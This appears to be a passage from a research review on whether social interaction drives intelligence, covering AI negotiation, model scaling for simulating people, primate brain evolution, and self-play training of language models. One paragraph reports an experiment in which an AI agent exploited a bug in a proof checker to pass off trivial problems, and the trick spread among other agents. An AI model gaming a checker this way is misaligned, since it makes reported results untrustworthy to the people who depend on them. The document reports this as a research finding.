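Negotiation is harder to score. In a 2025 competition, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues had people write instructions for AI negotiators and ran well over 100,000 negotiations between them. Warm negotiators did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share, so the best approach depends partly on whether you want the biggest share of this deal or a partner who will deal with you again. The AI negotiators only faced each other, so the results don't show how well AI negotiates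 with people.

Someone who favours the social route can reply that this isn't a by-product of non-social learning, because language models learn from novels, arguments and online discussions in which people constantly guess what others are thinking. Ackerman himself makes this point as a reason to suspect mimicry. To separate the two kinds of learning, researchers would have to train a model only on text without social content, and there isn't much of it.

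The reply is convincing about where the skill comes from, but it supports a weaker claim than the one about arms races. Language models have learned from a record of social life, mostly without having to outwit anyone who was adapting to them. The plot of a novel, for example, doesn't change when a reader learns to predict it.

### Do stronger models simulate people better?

Joon Sung Park thinks larger models no longer get better at simulating people. He told Sequoia Capital that this is because the big AI companies are building rational machines, whereas people are irrational. If he is right, a machine could become superhuman at problems with right answers without getting better at understanding people.

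The most direct test is by Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*. They took 85 models with the same design and training text but different amounts of computing power, which varied by a factor of 100. They then measured how well each model predicted people's answers to a global values survey, their choices in psychology experiments, and how Americans' survey answers changed over the years. The errors followed a scaling law, a simple formula that relates error to computing power:

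log(error) = a − b × log(computing power)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each task. The formula explained 85% of the variation between models on the values survey, 88% on the changing answers and 97% on the experiments. So, at least among these small models, more computing power improved predictions of people quite steadily.

Ziems and colleagues found exceptions when they added 35 larger models. They expected no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the psychology tasks, including some about attitudes to risk. Special training on human behaviour made larger models clearly better than smaller ones on only one of the five tasks that were hardest to improve. Predictions of how individuals' answers change over the years also improved slowly. The best model was right 65% of the time, and gaining another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing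 power. The researchers estimate that accuracy can reach at most about 77%, a limit that may reflect how unpredictable lives are more than any weakness in the models.

A model's general ability was also a better guide to its accuracy for some populations than for others. It explained 60% of the variation in how accurately models predicted Canadians' survey answers, but only 6% for Pakistanis. The link tended to be closer for places that appeared more often in a sample of training text. For Canadians, tests of common sense were the best guide to a model's accuracy and programming ability was among the worst, so the best model at programming won't necessarily be the best at predicting people.

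*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found a closer link between predicting people's responses and general knowledge and reasoning. It tested 45 models on 20 sets of human answers and choices, with a score of 0 for assuming every answer is equally popular and 100 for a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8. Scores rose with model size but not with more thinking time, and had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. This doesn't prove the two abilities depend on each other, because larger models tend to be better at almost everything.

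Park's argument about how companies turn their models into assistants is better supported. A "base" model has only learned to predict text. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and reason correctly, which is called post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after this step, using nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people in psychology experiments. Post-training made almost every model worse at predicting what people did, and training for reasoning worsened predictions slightly more than training to follow instructions.

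The effects were small but growing. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap between the base model and the assistant rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. Post-training doesn't have to have this effect. Binz and others trained Centaur on human choices, and even in new kinds of experiments it predicted choices better than its base model, by 0.28 standard deviations.

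Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that large assistants beat their base models. Hu's team asked assistants to estimate what percentage of a group would give each answer, whereas Binz's team looked at how much probability a model gave to each individual's actual response. An assistant may be good at estimating how a group will answer and still be bad at imitating one person in it. Hu's team also found that training to follow instructions improved estimates on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions that divide people.

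So Park seems to be wrong that size has stopped helping models simulate people, at least for base models of up to 70 billion parameters, but right that the usual training of assistants makes them worse at it. This matters less for superintelligence than for his company, because simulating people includes copying their mistakes and mood swings, which a good negotiator needs to anticipate only roughly. Written reasoning did not improve simulation in Hu's tests, but it made models nearly perfect in Ackerman's game, where they had to work out what others knew and act on it.

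### Learning how the physical world works

Yuan and Chua (2026) make a case similar to Yann LeCun's for AI that learns how the physical world works. *Situation Perception* argues that superintelligence requires an internal simulation of possible futures, a compressed long-term memory, and learning by acting instead of just watching. Someone who has only watched umbrellas and rain might predict rain from umbrellas, but opening an umbrella would show them that it doesn't cause rain. The paper reports no experiments. One of its three proposed tests is a false-belief problem, so its physical route also includes reasoning about other minds.

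Some of the best evidence for a gap of this kind comes from video games. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) built simplified versions of 100 popular games and gave 106 people two minutes on each game they tried. The games paused every second for the AI models, which then took 12 to 18 times as long as the people. Even so, the best of seven models reached 8.5% of the typical human score. The models did worst at games that needed memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

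The average exaggerates the gap somewhat because it is a geometric mean, so a few very low scores pull it down sharply. A model that reached 30% of the human level on two thirds of the games and 1% on the rest would average about 10%. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2, are also well behind today's. As with Moravec's paradox, a machine's weakness at something people find easy doesn't show that it must master that skill before it can surpass people at other things.

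Genewein and colleagues give a better reason to think the physical world matters. They doubt that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could have worked out general relativity, however much text it had, because it would have lacked concepts such as universal gravitation. It would also have needed observations to test its ideas, since a proof checker can check a theory's mathematics but not whether the theory describes the actual universe.

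### Where the social route fits

Their report describes four routes to superintelligence, all starting from AI that roughly matches an ordinary person. By the report's standard, a superintelligence would have to outperform, in virtually every field, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

| Route | What drives it | Role of other agents |
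|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, data and larger models | Optional, as a source of data |
| New methods | Better designs and ways of learning | None required |
| Groups of agents | Division of labour, markets or central coordination | Essential |
| Recursive improvement | AI improves its code, its data or how it organises groups | Essential only for the last of these |

The routes can combine, and Genewein and colleagues don't say which is most likely. Joel Leibo, who led the work on automatic curricula, is a co-author, so the social route isn't an afterthought. But only one of the four routes is entirely social.

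Groups would matter most if individual systems stopped improving. Suppose AI systems stalled at about human level while computing power kept growing tenfold a year. After three years, companies could run a thousand times as many copies, which together might achieve things that no single copy could. It is unclear whether near-identical copies would gain much by working together. Genewein and colleagues note that today's groups of AI agents often save time by working in parallel, rather than by specialising as people do.

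Even this route may need less social intelligence than human cooperation does. People have to infer what their colleagues know from a few words and gestures, but copies of an AI system can share their memories directly, and an AI manager could talk to every worker at once. That removes much of the guesswork that Nicholas Humphrey thought made social life demanding, unless the copies have different goals or have to work with people.

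Checkable tasks may also become a bottleneck. Once AI is better than any human, people can no longer judge its work by comparing it with their own. Open-ended goals such as scientific progress would still test it, but they give slow and noisy feedback, much as negotiation does.

Capable systems also look for flaws in the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment think these agents could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats.

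## Evidence from brain evolution and human psychology

People who favour the social route often cite our own species, its best-known example, as proof that it works. This argument depends on the social brain hypothesis, the claim that the demands of group life drove the growth of primate brains and intelligence. Biologists developed the hypothesis from Nicholas Humphrey's idea that our ancestors became intelligent by dealing with one another.

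### Group size, fruit and brains

In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates and found that those living in larger groups had relatively more neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of the work of perception and planning. His formula was

log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

where the neocortex ratio is the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain. Doubling the ratio multiplies the predicted group size by about ten. Dunbar's explanation was that primates have to keep track of relationships as well as individuals, and relationships multiply quickly. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs, and a group of 50 contains 1,225.

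The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a predicted group size of 148 people, known as "Dunbar's number". When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues recalculated it in 2021, one method gave a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 520 people and another gave 2 to 336. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to be of much use, though the trend across primates could still be real.

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) is the best-known challenge to the trend. It reported that fruit-eaters have brains about 25% larger than those of leaf-eaters of the same body size. None of its measures of social life predicted brain size after allowing for diet, body size and shared ancestry. Ancestry matters because ten closely related monkey species that inherited large brains and large groups from one ancestor are closer to one piece of evidence than to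 ten. Fruit might favour large brains because it is hard to find, or because it supplies the energy to run them. DeCasien didn't rule out a social influence, and says in the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017) that foraging, social structures and cognitive abilities probably evolved together.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) found that *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. They criticised earlier studies for assuming that brains adapt instantly when a species changes its way of life. In their model brains adapt gradually, so a species that recently switched to eating leaves may still have a brain the size of a fruit-eater's. Among 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size not explained by body size. Switching to leaves was associated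 with smaller brains, while switching from a mating system in which a male's range overlaps those of several females to one in which both sexes have several mates was associated with larger brains. But once the model accounted for mating system, doubling the group size was associated with a brain 2.7% smaller after 73 million years, an effect that seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. The complexity of relationships may therefore matter more than the size of the group.

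Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure brains. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022) reviewed 44 analyses and found that sociality tends to correlate with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet tends to correlate with brain size relative to the body. A gorilla, for example, has a much larger brain than a capuchin monkey, but a smaller one relative to its body. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicted primates' performance on cognitive tests better than relative size did, which favours the social explanation.

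Dunbar again defended the link between brain size and group size in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026). He argues that two studies that found no link had tested what allows brains to grow, not what makes growth worthwhile. Similarly, income may predict house size better than number of children does, even if people want more space for their children. In his analysis, larger brains went with living in large groups as a defence against predators, but only species that ate more fruit could evolve much larger brains.

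He also warns against fitting a single line to different kinds of primate. Suppose one family has species that live in groups of 5, 10 and 15, with brain scores of 3, 4 and 5. Another has groups of 15, 20 and 25, with scores of 1, 2 and 3. Within each family, larger groups go with larger brains, but a line through all six species slopes downwards.

Dunbar's account reconciles many of the findings, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a strong effect of diet no longer counts against it. Brain size is also a crude measure of intelligence. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026) note that it is closely tied to regulating the body, processing sensory information and planning movement as well.

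MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by testing behaviour. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, they gave 96 lemurs from six species a chance to steal food from a person who was watching or from one who was facing away. Species that live in larger groups were better at choosing the person who couldn't see them, but no better at a non-social task that required self-control. Six species is a small sample, but the result counts against the idea that skills developed for social life automatically transfer to other problems.

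Studies of other animals have mixed results. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the hypothesis, while *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) does not. Octopuses have large brains and mostly live alone, so living in groups can't be the only way to evolve a large brain.

### What a large brain costs and earns

Correlations can't show what made human brains grow. Living in larger groups might favour larger brains, or brains that had grown for another reason might make larger groups manageable. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) adds that human brain growth happened only once, so its causes may differ from those in other primates.

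González-Forero and Gardner (2018) used a different method in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. They modeled a female who divides her energy among growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. She uses her brain to learn and remember skills, which help her get more energy from four kinds of challenge. Using measurements of how much energy a brain uses, they searched for the mix of challenges that would produce adults with human-sized brains and bodies.

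| Challenge | Example | Best-fitting share | Usual effect on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | 60% | Larger |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | 30% | Smaller |
| Between groups | Two people outsmarting another two | 10% | Smaller |
| Between individuals | Outsmarting one person | About 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how quickly the returns to skill diminish |

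The percentages are shares of the challenges people face, not of brain growth. In the best-fitting version of the model, ecological challenges drive brain growth and social challenges hold it back.

Cooperation makes brains smaller because people can rely on a partner's skill instead of spending energy on their own. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) explains why competition may not sustain large brains either. A rival can become more skilled as you do, unlike a nut, which stays equally hard to crack. When rivals have large brains, winning energy from them can become so difficult that growing a brain is no longer worth the energy. The females in the model then put their energy into early reproduction, and brain size may cycle or collapse.

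In the model, even hard ecological challenges produced human-sized brains only if the returns to learning diminished slowly. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, because a child who can learn from a whole community doesn't soon run out of useful things to learn, but this is a guess because the model doesn't include culture. The model also leaves out some of the main rewards of social success, such as mates and allies. Winning a contest brings only energy, so the model doesn't test whether clever people had more children because they attracted more mates.

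*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used a later version of the model to reproduce the brain and body sizes of our own species and six of its relatives and ancestors. Natural selection in this version acts directly only on the ovarian follicles that determine fertility, and large brains evolve as a by-product. That is partly because the model assumes that survival doesn't depend on the brain and that fertility depends only on follicles, so a larger brain can help only by supplying energy to grow them. The Konrad Lorenz Institute, where González-Forero did some of this work, cautions that confirming the result would require comparisons with models that include selection for cognition.

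### A runaway contest for mates

In 2006, Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose modelled a social arms race in which genes control how well males learn and how many social tricks their brains can hold. Males invent tricks or copy them from others, and males with better tricks father more children.

At first the tricks don't spread, because few males can learn what others invent. Once some can, a brain that holds more tricks becomes more useful, which allows more tricks to spread. Brains and the stock of tricks grow together until the disadvantages of a large brain stop them. This takes about 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years per generation.

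The model shows that a runaway contest could have produced large brains, if outwitting rivals brought enough extra children to outweigh the disadvantages of a larger brain. It is much less clear whether this happened. Human brains tripled in size over about four million years, and Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* that the growth happened within species. That seems to fit a long, gradual process better than one short burst. The argument about superintelligence also requires that tricks for winning mates be useful for other things, which the model doesn't establish.

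### Toddlers, apes and culture

Gavrilets and Vose's arms race depends on males copying each other's tricks. Some researchers think that learning from others was the main advantage of human intelligence, and that outwitting them mattered less. The best-known evidence is a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half.

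On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and chimpanzees each got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as following someone's gaze or learning from a demonstration, the children got 74% right and the apes about 35%. In one task, an experimenter showed how to pop open a tube to get the reward inside. The children tended to copy the experimenter, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it.

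If humans had more of every kind of intelligence, the toddlers should have been ahead on both sets of tasks. Herrmann's team concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from each other, an idea called the cultural intelligence hypothesis. McElreath describes it as a combination of the ecological and social accounts, because much of what people learn from each other is how to deal with nature.

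The comparison has weaknesses. Humans ran the tests, which probably made the social tasks harder for the apes, as the primatologist Christophe Boesch objected. The children had also spent more than two years around people who talked to them and taught them, so some of their lead may come from upbringing.

History provides more evidence that human success depends heavily on culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. The Yandruwandha knew how to prepare it safely, but the explorers didn't, and they died in a place where other people had lived for thousands of years. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Edmonds and Gershenson similarly credit shared knowledge with allowing people to live in places as different as the tundra and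 the Kalahari.

The cultural account supports a different social route from arms races. It suggests that a learner should copy others, ask them questions and build on what they know, more than try to outwit them.

### Are social and general intelligence separate in people?

If social skill and general intelligence were the same thing, people who are good at one would nearly always be good at the other. How closely the two go together depends on the test. One popular test, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, shows photographs of people's eyes and asks which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. In 2014 Crystal Baker and colleagues combined many studies and found that scores on this test had a correlation of 0.24 with intelligence, which means either score predicts about 6% of the variation in the other.

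Unreliable tests make a correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose scores from two sittings correlate at 0.6 for the Eyes test and 0.9 for an intelligence test. An observed correlation of 0.24 between the two tests would then imply a correlation of 0.24/√(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.33, between the underlying abilities. Part of this correlation may come from vocabulary, because people who don't know the words on the Eyes test can't choose the right one.

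Broader evidence also suggests that social and physical reasoning overlap but are not identical. Victoria Bryan and John Mayer combined 87 studies in 2021 and concluded that reasoning about people is statistically distinguishable from reasoning about things. In 2010 Herrmann's team compared how individuals scored across its tests and found that social and physical skills formed separate clusters in the children but not in the chimpanzees.

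Researchers have often treated autism as evidence that social and physical reasoning are separable. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith tested whether children understood that another person can hold a false belief. Sixteen of 20 autistic children failed, while 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, although the autistic children had higher average mental ages.

Later work complicated this picture. Francesca Happé found in 1995 that autistic children typically needed the verbal ability of an average nine-year-old to pass such tests, while other children needed only that of a four-year-old. Some autistic children may therefore use general reasoning to work out what other children grasp intuitively. The sociologist Damian Milton has argued that non-autistic people are bad at understanding autistic people, so some apparent deficits may be failures of understanding on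 both sides.

Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, shows that being sociable is not the same as being socially intelligent. People with it often have an intellectual disability and great difficulty with spatial tasks, but are talkative and strongly drawn to other people, which at first suggested good social intelligence. In 2000, Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan found that children with the condition were no better at false-belief tests than other children with similar levels of disability. Many people with it also trust strangers too readily and struggle to keep friends.

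Some autistic people are excellent mathematicians or programmers, which shows that someone can reason very well without typical social intuition. But they learned language and mathematics from other people, so their example isn't evidence that anyone could develop these abilities without a society.

### What makes a group intelligent

Social skill might matter more for groups than for individuals. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested this in 2010 with 699 people in groups of two to five, who did tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained more than 40% of the variation in performance between groups.

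This "collective intelligence" had a correlation of only 0.15 with members' average intelligence and 0.26 with their average score on the Eyes test. Groups also did better when members spoke about equally often. Groups with more women did better too, mostly because women scored higher on the Eyes test. But the study had fewer than 200 groups, so each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15. This study alone can't show that social sensitivity matters more than intelligence.

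Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got very different results in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in performance between groups, and neither equal speaking time nor the number of women predicted how well a group did. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues combined data from 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and reported that how well members worked together mattered more than their individual skill.

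The larger sample is good evidence that teamwork matters. The special role of social sensitivity is much less certain, especially because people who score well on the Eyes test also tend to be more intelligent. All these groups did short experimental tasks, which are very different from running a research institute or a company.

### From evolution to machines

People also use human evolution to argue about how fast AI could improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) observes that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' and infers that large gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more hardware.

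He also argues that better ways of thinking made extra brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If our ancestors had gained nothing from thinking more, these improvements would have let a smaller brain do the same work, and natural selection would have favored it because it used less energy. Brains grew instead, much as people may use more light when lamps become cheaper to run.

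A runaway social contest would weaken this evidence. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers a fraction s more children than average. Its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations, while one with a 10% advantage has a 20% chance and takes about 180.

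If competition for mates turned slight improvements in thinking into large reproductive advantages, brains could have kept evolving quickly even as the improvements became smaller. Yudkowsky accepts that such gains wouldn't carry over to a machine working on protein folding, which gets no large advantage from being slightly better than its rivals. He thinks this effect leaves little room for diminishing returns overall. But the more of our brains' growth this competition explains, the less we can infer from that growth about how easily an AI could improve itself.

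He considers a similar objection about culture, that humans may have got so far ahead of chimpanzees mainly because they began to pool knowledge, which a species can start doing only once. He replies that people may still be bad at pooling knowledge compared with AI systems, which could copy skills directly.

The arms races in González-Forero and Gardner's model failed because getting energy from clever rivals became too hard. But an AI system that loses a training game can have as much electricity for the next one as the winner, so that failure is weak evidence against training machines through competition. Even if rivalry did produce human intelligence, it might not be the best training for a machine, because developers can reward a correct proof directly and evolution could not.

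Humans can prove theorems, although our distant ancestors didn't need to do so to survive, which shows that abilities can transfer to very different problems. But this is true whether foraging, rivalry or culture shaped their brains, so it doesn't favour the social route over the others.

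## Evidence from machines trained or run in groups

Researchers can train a machine alone or against others, then test whether the abilities it gains from dealing with other agents help it with unrelated tasks. Nobody can run a similar experiment on human evolution, which would mean repeating it without rivals to see whether people still became able to prove theorems.

### How self-play works

In self-play, a system plays a game against a copy of itself, and the rules determine who won. The training program makes the winner's choices more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved system then replaces the copy, and the process repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, a new version replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of a set of test games, so that a lucky streak wouldn't count as progress.

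The scoring step needs some care, because one side often has an advantage. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by self-play and scored each game relative to what that side usually gets:

credit = result − average recent result for that game and side

Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the player who moves first wins 70% of the time. The first player's average result is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. Subtracting these averages gives the first player a credit of 0.6 for a win and the second player 1.4. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters per move to almost none, and their scores on reasoning tests fell.

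Self-play can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but training against a pool of past opponents helps. Suppose the pool starts with one player who always plays rock, and each new player makes the choice that does best against the whole pool, keeping the previous choice if there is a tie. The pool then gains three players who choose paper, six who choose scissors, nine who choose rock, and so on. The newest player still cycles, but each run makes up a smaller share of the pool, and the three choices approach a third each, which is the mix nobody can exploit. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that a process of this kind approaches an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

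Large systems use versions of the same idea that need less computation. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played about 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

### Skill that stayed in the game

The best-known success of self-play is AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2018. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, it won 155 and lost 6. The same algorithm worked for all three games, but the researchers had to train a separate neural network for each, and the chess network couldn't play Go.

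Poker may be a better test than chess, which is hardly a social task. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker over 10,000 hands. Its self-play training took eight days and would have cost about $150 on rented computers. Poker players bluff and try to read each other, but Pluribus aimed for a strategy that would be hard for any opponent to exploit, and it didn't adapt to the habits of the people it was playing. A machine can therefore be superhuman at a game of bluffing without learning anything about its particular opponents, which counts against the premise that social tasks require general faculties.

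Diplomacy is harder to master through self-play, because its seven players negotiate alliances in conversation and then move secretly. Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games in 2022, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It combined a language model trained on messages between human players with a separate planning program. Self-play alone would not have been enough, since agents that train only with copies of themselves develop conventions that people don't share. Cicero could persuade players to support an attack, but it had no way to apply that skill outside Diplomacy.

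One early project did test for transfer. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), simulated agents played hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps, and got no reward for touching the objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in with ramps, and later they "surfed" to the shelters on top of boxes. As many as six strategies appeared in turn, each in response to the one before.

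The researchers then gave the agents five new tasks, including counting objects and building a shelter. They compared them with agents that had trained alone, rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, and with agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster or performed better by the end of training on three of the five tasks. This is evidence of some transfer, but solo training worked about as well or better on the other two, and all the tasks took place in the same world of boxes and ramps.

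### Do language models learn to reason from games?

Language models allow a much wider test because they can attempt mathematics problems after learning a game. Liu and colleagues trained models by self-play on three simple games: tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards, and a negotiation in which two players trade resources that they value differently. They then tested the models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

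| Model | Average score before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

So training on games improved scores on unrelated problems, and self-play did better than imitation for every model. Self-play also did better than training against a fixed opponent. A model that trained against one of Google's Gemini models went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than the self-play model's, apparently because it had learned that opponent's weaknesses. The self-play model kept winning 51 or 52% of its games against recent versions of itself, as one would expect if both sides were improving together.

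It is less clear that the models learned anything social. Training Qwen3-4B on three-card poker alone raised its average to 43.4, nearly as much as training on all three games. Liu and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning. Working through cases one at a time was about equally common in the games (72%) and in the mathematics (71%), while calculating an average payoff appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the mathematics. Both methods are useful, but a model could also learn them from a probability textbook.

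A more serious doubt is whether the games mattered at all. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that rewarding one Qwen model at random raised its score on a mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained much less or nothing. Training can evidently bring out abilities that a Qwen model already has. In the SPIRAL results, the two Qwen3 models gained about 10 points and Llama gained 2. Liu and colleagues reply that their model collapsed when trained against an opponent that moved at random, so not just any reward would do. That weakens the doubt, but it doesn't show that games are better than the same amount of training on ordinary problems.

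Two projects in 2026 built on this work. In *Stratagem*, training on several games gave better results than training on one game on six of nine tests. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison missing from the earlier work, between training on games and training on other problems. Li and colleagues had a language model invent 26 games and combined them with the three from SPIRAL. A large model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. Other copies of the smaller models learned from an equal amount of text containing Qwen3-32B's solutions to logic puzzles, spatial puzzles and competition mathematics. Li and colleagues then tested all the models on 13 sets of reasoning and knowledge problems.

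| Model | Before | Non-game problems | Three SPIRAL games | All 29 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |
| Average gain | | 11.8 | 9.5 | 12.4 |

Training on the larger set of games helped three models more, while training on the non-game problems helped the fourth more, by 5.8 points. The average gains across the four models are almost the same. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the reasoning is about. When Li and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B's score fell to 28.8, far below its score before training.

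The details of the games make a social explanation even less likely. Half of the new games are board games with no hidden information, and in the negotiation games, players choose trades from a menu and never have to persuade anyone. Qwen3-4B scored 45.7 on mathematics after training on the games and 40.6 after training on the non-game data, even though competition mathematics made up 43% of the non-game data. Li and colleagues suggest that the new betting and negotiation games helped because their scoring involves a lot of arithmetic. Greater variety also raised the average score, from 59.1 with 4 kinds of game to 63.5 with 23, when the amount of data was fixed.

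Only the second stage of the project involved an opponent that adapted. In that stage, each model that had learned from the games trained by self-play, which added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. An average self-play run took about 760 hours of processor time, while an average imitation run took about 23. The non-game problems have known answers, so a model could have kept training on them with verifiable rewards, although Li and colleagues argue that these problems have no further use at this stage. Without a comparison between self-play and this kind of training, we can't tell whether even the self-play gains came from having an opponent.

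### Arguments inside a single model

Some researchers think the social element may be in how a model reasons, even when it trains alone. When models write out their reasoning, the text often reads like someone arguing with themselves, with phrases like "wait" or "that can't be right". *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies these exchanges. James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, two of its co-authors, based their description of single reasoning models as small societies on this work.

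The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect the exchanges in models' reasoning on 8,262 problems. Gemini counted questions that the text went on to answer, shifts of viewpoint, clashes between viewpoints, and reconciliations. The team compared DeepSeek-R1, which was trained for reasoning, with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. Adjusted for length, the share of texts with question-and-answer exchanges was about 35 percentage points higher for R1 than for V3. The share was 21 points higher for shifts of viewpoint and 19 points higher for reconciliations.

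Gemini also divided each text among imagined speakers and rated their personalities. When Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, Gemini assigned 82% of the text to the right person with two speakers and 69% with four. This shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but not that a text by one model contains several speakers. A good reader could also divide Hamlet's soliloquies between a cautious man and an impulsive one, even though Hamlet speaks them all.

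Kim and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in a small version of R1 that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in conversation. They strengthened it while the model worked on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing it lowered accuracy only to 23.8%, so the unmodified model doesn't seem to have depended much on this kind of surprise.

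Strengthening the surprise pattern made the model check its work about six more times per puzzle, but the team estimates that checking and three similar habits account for only about a fifth of the improvement. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns also helped, by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening random patterns unrelated to conversation.

The societies of thought paper also reports training small models on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The models produced more conversational exchanges as training went on, although these earned no reward. Models that had first studied solutions written as dialogues learned faster than models that had studied monologue solutions to the same problems. After 40 rounds of training, the dialogue version of a Qwen model was right 38% of the time and the monologue version 28%.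 A copy that had studied neither was at about 6%, according to a forum commentary, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*. All three Qwen models eventually reached similar accuracy. With a Llama model, however, the dialogue version still led the monologue version by 40% to 18% after 150 rounds.

It is hard to say whether "society" describes more than a style of text. Kim and colleagues argue that the structure is more than stylistic, but they take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion. According to the commentary, the results are also consistent with a model that has simply learned which patterns of speech help it reason.

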